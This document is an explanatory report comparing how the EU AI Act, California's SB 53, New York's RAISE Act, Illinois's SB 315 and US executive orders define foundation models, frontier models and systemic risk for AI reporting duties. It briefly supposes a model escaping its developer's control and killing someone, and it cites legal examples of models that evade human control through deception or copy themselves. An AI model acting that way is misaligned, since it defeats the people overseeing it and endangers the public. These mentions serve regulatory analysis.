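# Defining "foundation model" and "systemic risk" for AI reporting requirements

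## Why reporting duties depend on definitions

AI reporting requirements oblige companies that build powerful AI models to tell a government that a model exists, report the results of its safety tests, or disclose that something has gone wrong. Such rules are already in force in the European Union and California, and those in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. None of them covers all AI. Spam filters and the software that ranks search results, for example, fall outside them. To specify which models they meant, lawmakers defined the kind of model covered, the company responsible for it and the harms that count.

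A reporting duty applies only to the models and events that its definitions cover. Under California's SB 53, the first US state law written for the most advanced models, developers must tell the state about any "critical safety incident". The law defines these incidents as involving only "frontier models", which are "foundation models" (roughly, models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than a set amount of computation. If a model just below that threshold escaped its developer's control and somebody died, the developer would not have to report it to California. The statute's only provision for models below the threshold is that frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report such incidents, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

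### How a large model is made

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the search for good values for the weights, and developers usually do it in stages.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous collection of text, often with images or audio, through the model. The model predicts what comes next in each fragment, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a very large number of adjustments, the model can write fluently and encodes much of the knowledge in the data. It is still awkward to use because it continues the user's text instead of replying to it.

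In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, medical documents or legal documents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's conversational behaviour and its skill at programming and mathematics, so a model can become considerably more capable after pre-training has ended. SB 53's measure of computation therefore includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

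A developer can release a model by putting it behind a website, selling other companies a connection to it for their software, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. Many companies use a model internally for some time before outsiders see it. The laws differ on which event counts as a release. In California, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The EU term is "placing on the market", and the European Commission reads it to include some purely internal uses, such as when a company relies on the model for a process essential to a service it sells.

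Most of the laws measure a model by its training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and the main EU threshold is a tenth of that.

The abbreviation FLOPs can mean a total number of operations, but it also often means a speed, operations per second, and the two are easy to confuse. President Biden's executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used both. It set one threshold for models at 10^26 total operations and another for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven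 and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands FLOPs as operations "per second" even though the thresholds it describes are totals.

### Models and products

People usually use a model through a product that combines it with an interface, standing instructions, filters and often a connection to search engines or company files. The same model may run in a tutoring app, a customer service line and a programming tool. The 2023 executive order made this distinction by defining an "AI model" as a component of an information system and an "AI system" as any software, hardware, application or tool that operates in whole or in part using AI.

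The EU regulates AI systems according to their use. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as high-risk because it can affect a person's career, regardless of the size of the model inside. The rules for general-purpose AI models (the EU's term for nearly the same thing as foundation models) apply to the model itself, before anyone has settled on a use. These rules include the duties to report on advanced models.

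A company that only builds applications on somebody else's model therefore has few or none of these duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines frontier developers as only those who have trained a frontier model or started to train one. In the EU, such a company is a "downstream provider", which receives documentation from the model's maker and takes on a maker's duties only if it modifies the model very heavily. Adding safeguards to a product also doesn't change the status of the model inside. Biden's order covered models with dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching them.

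### The laws and orders

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on large models and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). But according to CSIS, the order's threshold of 10^26 operations remains the reference point for most state bills, and the negotiators of the EU AI Act used it as a benchmark.

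The EU AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it starts enforcing them, including through fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain which models and companies it regards as covered. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Code of Practice, also from 2025, is a voluntary set of measures that a company can follow to demonstrate compliance. A company that uses its own methods instead must persuade the Commission that they are adequate.

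US states have moved faster than Congress. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act had a more complicated passage, partly because of its definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in her signing memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then replaced the text with one that closely follows California's. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm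 alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois was the third state to act. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of it applies from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework (a developer's written account of how it manages severe risks) and to hire an independent auditor start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three anyway.

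The current federal measure, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is an executive order of 2 June. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It also specifies that its provisions on model release do not authorise a mandatory licence.

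### The order of the questions

A company that wants to know whether it has to report anything can work through four questions, in this order:

1. Is this a covered model at all?
2. Does a stricter tier of rules apply?
3. Which company is responsible for the model, and does it offer or operate the model where the law applies?
4. What must that company report, to which authority, and by when?

The EU and US states differ most in how they decide who faces stricter duties. The EU applies them to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. The state laws use a developer's revenue, so two companies with identical models can have different duties.

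Tarnbrook, an invented company in San Francisco, has revenue of $800 million in 2026. In February 2027 it starts to train a text model, which it expects to take 2 × 10^26 operations, and it plans to sell access across Europe and the United States. Under the EU rules this is a general-purpose AI model, since it generates language and will far exceed the 10^23 operations that the guidelines treat as indicative. The stricter tier also applies, because the Act presumes that a model above 10^25 has the most advanced capabilities. Tarnbrook is the responsible "provider" because it will sell the model under its own name. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which in practice means around the start of training and perhaps a year before the first sale. In California, Tarnbrook becomes a frontier developer when the training run begins, and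 a "large" one because its revenue is above $500 million. It must then send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model. It must also report any critical safety incident to that office, normally within 15 days. New York classifies the company in the same way but requires the incident report within 72 hours, sent to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, also sets 72 hours and requires the report to go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

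Small changes in the facts would lead to different duties. If Tarnbrook had planned a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under the three state laws but would keep all its duties in the EU. If its revenue had been $300 million, it would still have to report incidents in California, but it would not have to provide the safety framework or the regular summaries. A customer that builds a contract-drafting tool on Tarnbrook's model, without retraining it, would have nothing to report as a developer under any of these laws.

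### What a wrong definition costs

A definition that is too wide puts expensive duties on people whose models are harmless. Providers in the EU's stricter tier have to run evaluations and adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. New York will charge large developers for the running costs of the office that supervises them, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with billions in revenue can absorb these costs, but they could decide whether a small firm's project goes ahead. SB 53 applies to very few developers, yet critics still argued that it could burden them unduly and hold back innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A definition that is too wide probably also leaves the authority's staff less time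 for reports about riskier models, because they have to read reports about harmless ones.

If the definition is too narrow, a dangerous model can reach the public without any authority hearing about it. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he warned that it could create "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be equally or more dangerous. The California legislature accepted this risk, at least for now, in the law he signed a year later. In the law's opening findings, it states that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledges that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation.

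The narrow error is also much harder to notice. A company that the rules cover by mistake knows it and has reason to complain. In the EU, it can argue when it notifies the Commission that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities. A company whose model the rules miss files nothing, and an authority may first learn of the model after it has caused harm. For this reason, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. California's officials have no such power. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but any change requires a new act of the legislature.

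SB 53 requires the department to consider more than accuracy in that review. Developers should ideally be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. These aims favour a number that a company can calculate in advance, even if it is a crude guide to danger. The federal order of June 2026 gives these aims much less weight. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyber operations. A developer cannot tell from a published threshold whether its model is covered and has to ask the government.

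## What counts as a foundation model

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" at Stanford University in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They used it for any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. Pre-training usually uses self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of its training data, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Downstream tasks are the model's later uses, such as sorting complaints or answering legal questions.

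The Stanford researchers coined "foundation model" to describe a change in how people build AI. Developers used to train a separate model for each task. By 2021 they were adapting almost all of the best language models from a handful of shared ones, such as Google's BERT, and any flaw in a shared model passed to everything built on it. This is one of the main reasons to regulate the model as well as the products. The researchers rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting. EU lawmakers later chose a nearly identical term, "general-purpose AI model".

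### Four definitions compared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 have since defined the same kind of model for purposes that include reporting. The order used a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model", for models that could also serve as weapons or help people make them. The table lists the criteria in each definition.

| Basis | Stanford report (2021) | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | AI Act, Article 3(63) (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
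|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad data | Broad data | A large amount of data, as one case | A broad data set |
| Training method | Generally self-supervision | Generally self-supervision | Self-supervision, as one case | None |
| Size | None | At least tens of billions of parameters | None in the article; one billion parameters in a recital | None |
| Generality | No separate condition | Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Significant generality, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Designed for generality of output |
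| Adaptability | Adaptable to a wide range of downstream tasks | No general condition | Fit for integration into a variety of downstream systems | Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks |
| Danger | None | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | None | None |

The training clauses exclude few models. Self-supervision is optional in every text that mentions it. In the AI Act, the whole training clause begins with "including where", so a model trained in some other way can still qualify. Training on broad data is required in the two American laws, but neither specifies how broad the data has to be.

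Only the executive order made size a condition. It set a minimum of tens of billions of parameters, which are the weights and similar numbers that training adjusts. Stanford had given both BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3 as examples of foundation models, but the minimum would have excluded BERT, which has 340 million parameters, and included GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The US government's usage was therefore narrower than the researchers'. The *Glossary* from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, treats "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, but notes that the AI community uses the shorter term without the size condition and that not all foundation models have dual-use abilities.

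The texts differ more on generality. California's condition depends on the developer's intent, because the model must be "designed for generality of output". The EU definition covers a model that "displays significant generality" and performs many tasks competently, whatever the developer intended. Suppose a company sets out to build a programming assistant and finds that it also writes good essays and gives sound medical advice. On a literal reading, the EU definition covers that model, but in California the company could argue that it never designed the model to be general. A model designed to be general that does everything badly would meet California's condition but not the EU's. Stanford's definition is looser than both, because it only requires that people can adapt the model. BERT qualified even though developers usually had to fine-tune it for each new task.

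Only the executive order's definition includes danger. It gives three examples of dangerous abilities: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to have such an ability. This definition is the most direct because it is based on the reason for regulating, but a company can hardly apply it before the model exists, and the order also required reports on planned training. The order therefore covered "potential" dual-use foundation models and, until the Commerce Department had set technical conditions, required reports on "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the model wasn't dangerous.

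For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the interim threshold was only 10^23 operations. A model trained mostly on protein sequences does not obviously meet the definition's requirements of broad training data and use across a wide range of contexts. The drafters seem to have wanted reports on these models anyway because of what they might do.

California's definition of "foundation model" has little practical effect at present, because the reporting duties begin only at 10^26 operations and most models that large are general-purpose. It would matter if a company used that much computation on a model for one purpose, such as forecasting the weather. The law's annual review might not address such a case. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier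 developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "foundation model".

### How the EU changed its term

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* recounts that ChatGPT's success in late 2022 left negotiators trying to fit tools with many shifting purposes into a scheme designed for tools with narrow ones.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already proposed a category of "general purpose AI system". Its December 2022 text covered systems that people could use in many contexts and that were meant to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation and question answering. A program that only recognised speech could therefore count as general-purpose. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an article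 on the OECD's AI policy site, objected that such wording made it hard to distinguish general-purpose systems from others.

The European Parliament took up the Stanford term in June 2023. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* reproduces its definition, which covered a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The Parliament separately defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that people could use in many applications it was not specifically designed for. A foundation model was thus a component that many systems could share. California's 2025 definition of a foundation model uses almost the same wording as the Parliament's but omits "at scale".

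The final AI Act did not keep the Parliament's term. It uses "general-purpose AI model" and has no separate category for foundation models or generative AI. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the rules for general-purpose AI as among the most controversial subjects in the autumn 2023 negotiations between the Parliament, Council and Commission. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged the Parliament's position. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

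The definition changed along with the name. The Parliament's version required a model to be trained on broad data and designed to be general, which a company would know about its own model. The final version depends on what the model can competently do, which somebody has to measure or estimate. The new wording is more flexible, which Gstrein and colleagues suggest may be why it was chosen. It is also harder to apply. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* warns that the definition could cover a wide variety of technologies and may lead to challenges before the Court of Justice.

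The negotiators had no agreed definition to adopt. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions in 2023 and found that they did not agree. Definitions conflated foundation models, generative AI (models that produce content such as text or pictures) and general-purpose AI systems, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, also found that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

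There is still no agreed definition. Schwab and colleagues collected 52 definitions from twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. The most common element, training on vast amounts of unlabelled data, appeared in only 22 of them. More than two thirds did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what "general" refers to. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments in the study imposed duties without defining the class of model, while definitions were more common in non-binding guidance and strategies. The EU is therefore unusual in having a binding definition that tries to capture generality, though Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their list of elements partly from the AI Act, which favours the EU in any comparison.

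### The Commission's working test

A company cannot easily tell from Article 3(63) whether its model shows "significant generality". One way to find out would be to count the tasks that the model performs well, but that would require an agreed list of tasks, a minimum number and a pass mark for each. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) assessed four approaches to the problem while the Act was under negotiation. The Commission decided that a precise list of tasks and capabilities was not feasible, and that the many companies affected needed something simple to check.

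Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Language includes speech and writing, and text includes computer code. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater degree than any other kind of output allows. It accepted that image and video models usually do fewer things, but included them because they can produce a wide range of visual material.

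The number comes from recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. According to this recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated that training such a model typically takes about 10^23 operations. It preferred computation to parameter count because computation reflects both model size and the amount of training data.

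The annex to the guidelines gives estimates for eight unnamed models of roughly this size, which show that parameter count and training computation are only loosely related. The largest, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, took the least computation, about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the Commission's threshold. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. The recital alone would instead point towards covering the largest model and give no reason to cover the smallest.

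The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations in its consultation, a tenth of the final figure. It says it raised the threshold because several of the models behind the lower figure came from universities and research non-profits, which had trained them only for research, so they did not represent the models that the Act should cover. Fewer models now qualify than companies had expected, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, but the number is still large. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at 10^23 operations and another 126 that might have reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

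The test also changed from a "rebuttable presumption" that a model was general-purpose in the working paper to an "indicative criterion" in the final version, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A presumption normally leaves the company to prove the contrary, whereas an indicative criterion is weaker on paper. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. In exceptional cases, a model that meets the criterion is outside the definition because it lacks generality or can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that misses it is inside because it is general and competent at many tasks. A company with an unusually capable small model therefore cannot assume that the model is outside the definition just because it falls below the threshold.

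### What "significant generality" adds

The European Commission gives examples of ordinary language models and more specialised models, most of them trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. It considers a language model trained on a broad range of internet text likely to be general-purpose.

A model trained only to play chess fails the criterion despite its size because it does not generate language, images or video. A weather model fails for the same reason. The Commission adds that the narrow range of tasks each model performs would confirm the result, so generality only supports a conclusion already determined by the type of output.

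A model that transcribes speech meets both parts of the criterion if it was trained with 10^24 operations, because it produces text. So does a model that composes songs from written prompts, because sung lyrics count as speech. The Commission nevertheless excludes both from the definition if they can only transcribe or make music. It designed the criterion as a proxy for generality, but in these cases it overrides the criterion because the models are not general.

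This exception is sensible because, without it, a company that sells dictation software could have to document its model for regulators in the same way as the maker of ChatGPT. But the company must still decide whether its model is general, which the number was supposed to settle, and the guidelines contain no rule for deciding when a set of tasks is narrow. If the dictation model also translates, summarises meetings and answers questions about them, it has presumably become general at some point, and the company has to judge where.

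The music example is less convincing than the one about dictation. The Commission treats text-to-image models as potentially general because they produce a wide range of visual outputs. A music model can write a lullaby, an advertising jingle or a film score, with lyrics on any subject, and recital 99 lists audio alongside text, images and video as content that suits many tasks. The guidelines do not explain why making any kind of picture counts as a wide range of tasks but making any kind of song does not. Perhaps the Commission thought that people put pictures to more uses, or that music models pose little risk, but the second reason is not relevant because the definition does not consider risk.

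The examples also suggest that "significant generality" is not a separate condition in practice. Article 3(63) requires it in addition to competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. But in every specialised example, the Commission considers only how many kinds of task the model can perform, and no model in these examples meets one condition but fails the other.

The other definitions would classify some of these models differently. The chess model meets none of them because its data is not broad. A weather model trained on many kinds of atmospheric data, which scientists then adapt to predict storms, floods and air quality, could well be a foundation model in Stanford's sense, because Bommasani and colleagues expected the concept to apply far beyond language. It is unclear whether the same model would have the "generality of output" in SB 53's definition, since all its outputs are about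 the atmosphere. California does not need to settle this yet, because 10^24 operations is a hundredth of its threshold.

More direct tests are under development. In 2025, Burden and colleagues proposed a test for the abilities behind general performance, including attention, comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning, and tried it on existing models. The Commission has left open the option of taking benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into account in future. Such tests would match the Act's wording more closely, but a company can run them only once it has a model.

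### Where a model ends and a system begins

All of these definitions depend on the word "model", and the laws also differ on what it means. RTR, the Austrian telecommunications regulator, makes the usual distinction that a general-purpose model becomes an AI system once somebody adds components such as a user interface. The AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI system" separately, in Article 3(66), and Schwab and colleagues found that the EU was the only one of their twenty jurisdictions to distinguish models from systems in binding law. Eight of the 52 definitions they collected use the word "system" while listing the properties of a model.

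SB 53 similarly mixes models and systems. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. Read literally, this could cover a whole chatbot, including its filters and search tools. Other parts of the statute suggest a narrower meaning, because they count the computing power used for training and describe weights as parameters "in a frontier model".

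Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) trace the history of this confusion in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. Most definitions in laws and standards went back to a few sources, above all the OECD, whose later revisions made the ambiguity worse. Definitions of "AI system" were about twice as common as definitions of "AI model", many of which described a model only as part of a system. The ambiguity was tolerable while governments regulated finished products, but it became a practical problem once laws such as the AI Act gave model developers their own duties.

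Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, "model" should mean the trained parameters and the architecture, the design that determines how the parameters combine. "System" would mean the model plus additional components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. Standing instructions, filters and a connected database would then be part of the system, while retraining that alters the parameters would change the model.

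Three real disputes serve as tests of the proposal. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the app had drawn the material out. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then allowed the service back after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the model's weights may still have contained traces of the data. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued that its matching algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia.

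The Clearview case also shows the limits of the proposal. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law mainly produced those outcomes, and that a better definition of "model" would probably not have changed them. The proposal also faces technical difficulties. Developers often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that runs alongside the original ones. Being made of trained weights suggests that an adapter is part of the model, yet a customer can attach or remove it like any other component.

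For reporting, the line matters most when one company modifies another's model, because in the EU a large enough modification makes the second company a provider. The question is less pressing when the original provider makes the changes, because the European Commission reads "model" broadly and treats everything the provider does to develop it after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. California deals with part of the problem through causation. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so officials may have to decide what the model contributed even when everyone agrees on what counts as the model.

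## What "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk" mean in law

A provider in the EU's stricter tier must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its models. A large developer in California must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risks" and send summaries of some of its assessments to the state. Thresholds for computation and revenue determine which companies have these duties, and the definitions of the two phrases determine which harms those companies must look for. A company with these duties can therefore leave a serious harm out of its reports if the harm falls outside the relevant definition.

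In the state laws, "catastrophic risk" means the risk of one very bad event. "Systemic risk" has a longer history, and the AI Act uses the term differently from how it is used in banking.

### Systemic risk in finance

When a bank fails, banks that lent to it lose money, and customers of other banks may rush to withdraw their savings, so sound banks can fail too. Economists documented such cascades in the bank runs of the 1930s and came to call the danger systemic risk, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a critical study of how EU technology law uses the term.

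In one of the most cited definitions, Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". By this definition, the collapse of one very large bank is not systemic if the rest of the financial system can absorb the loss. Schwarcz refined the idea after the 2008 financial crisis by describing how one event sets off a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

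EU law has had its own definition since 2010, in the regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the financial system. The regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy. All three definitions concern what happens to a system, and none depends on how sophisticated any single bank is.

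### The elements of Article 3(65)

The AI Act's definition is in Article 3(65), in the European Commission's *Article 3*. It has three elements:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the Union market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from harm that has happened or that people could reasonably foresee, whether to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general.
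3. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The value chain runs from the model's maker to the companies that build products on the model and the people who use those products. A flaw in the model can spread along this chain into a tutoring app, a bank's help desk and a recruiter's software.

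Recital 110 gives a long list of examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, help with weapons, models that copy themselves, and bias that harms communities. Only the last example, an event that leads to a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community, clearly resembles the financial idea.

Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so the definition of systemic risk does not by itself determine which models are covered. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model should also have to pose a systemic risk in the sense of Article 3(65), because otherwise a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky. The wording gives this argument little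 support, because Article 51 requires only that a model meet one of its conditions. According to *Recital 111*, systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities", so a model that has them should be considered to present such risks. In practice, the definition matters most after classification, when the provider must work out which risks to assess.

### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues show that "specific" can have at least three meanings here, and that the choice of meaning changes which risks count.

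Under the strictest reading, a risk would be specific to the most advanced models only if older models did not pose that kind of risk at all. People can already use older models to write disinformation or prepare cyberattacks, so this reading would exclude most risks from the definition, including many that recital 110 lists.

On a more moderate reading, a kind of risk that older models also pose is systemic if its probability and severity together are significantly higher in the most advanced models. Suppose an older model gives a would-be bioterrorist roughly the information a search engine would, while a new one can find the mistakes in a failed experiment. Both models pose a biological risk, but it is systemic only because of the extra help the new model provides.

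The loosest reading covers capabilities that the most advanced models share with other models, such as writing text or generating images. Under this reading, almost any widespread harm from a general-purpose model could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the one based on the level of risk is correct. The Act defines risk as a matter of degree, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models. Article 51 supports this reading too, because it measures these capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary writing were one of them. Their conclusion is probably the best account of the current law.

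However, this has the awkward consequence that a very high risk does not count if it is about equally high in older models. Risks that shrink as models improve are even harder to include. The paper's main example is hallucination, in which a model confidently makes false statements. One study it cites found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but if newer models make fewer false statements, a provider can argue that the risk is not specific to them. The best reply is that an advanced model's errors are more convincing and come with plausible sources, so people are more likely to act on them. Hacker and colleagues describe this argument as at best a "narrow road" to recognition as a systemic risk.

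Models well behind the frontier have also caused serious harm. The paper cites "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images and often run on such models. It proposes that the Act define systemic risk by its effects and state separately which models must be assessed for it. Lawmakers could then limit the duties by computation, benchmark scores, release date or company size without implying that all other models are harmless.

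### The market condition and the missing connections

The second element of the definition requires an effect on "the Union market". Mass discrimination violates people's rights, but its effect on that market may be indirect. On a narrow reading, only economic effects would count. That reading would fit the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market.

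Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the Union market includes the rights and rules that shape it. Article 3(65) describes a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, which suggests that harm to rights can be enough. They admit that the wording is not conclusive, because a provider or regulator still has to show an impact on the market. They would eventually delete this requirement, and they point out that the Digital Services Act, another EU law with the same legal basis, has no such requirement.

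Their broadest objection is that the Act looks at single models where finance looks at connections. A modest loss can bring down much larger banks if it occurs at the wrong point in the network. Hacker and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could cause comparable failures:

- Many organisations rely on one flawed model.
- Several models fail together, for example because their developers trained them on similar data.
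- A model's output feeds into a platform that amplifies it.
- Institutions such as police forces or banks build AI into important decisions.

None of these requires a model at the frontier.

The objection is only partly right, because the value chain element covers one important connection, the dependence of many products on a single model. But it does not cover failures caused by interactions between models from different companies. Each provider assesses its own model, and no provider is responsible for the combination.

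### The case for a narrow definition

Hacker and colleagues accept that clarity, the burden on small firms and the authority's limited resources can all justify restricting the duties to some models.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out five tasks for companies that sign the Code to carry out for each systemic risk: gathering general information about the risk, testing the model, mapping how harm could come about, estimating the risk, and monitoring it after release. Each additional risk that counts as systemic adds to this work, so a company could not easily predict its workload under an open-ended definition.

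Capability also matters in its own right. A model that can plan a cyberattack from start to finish poses a different danger from one that can only write a phishing email. If people can already cause a harm with older models, especially ones they can download, extra duties on the newest model may not prevent much of it. The AI Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, cover some of the remaining harms, but they don't apply to many ordinary chatbots.

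These are good reasons to limit how many companies have the duties, but weaker reasons to limit what those companies must examine. The most advanced models tend to have very many users, so a fault they share with older models can do more damage because more people rely on their answers. Recital 110 likewise describes systemic risk as increasing with reach as well as capability.

### The Digital Services Act's list

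The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, who must assess systemic risks from their services. The DSA never defines the term. According to Hacker and colleagues, Article 34 instead lists four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
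- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

Discrimination is clearly a systemic risk under the DSA because the article on fundamental rights mentions it. A platform does not have to determine whether the risk is specific to the most advanced platforms or affects the market. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risks better than the more recent AI Act.

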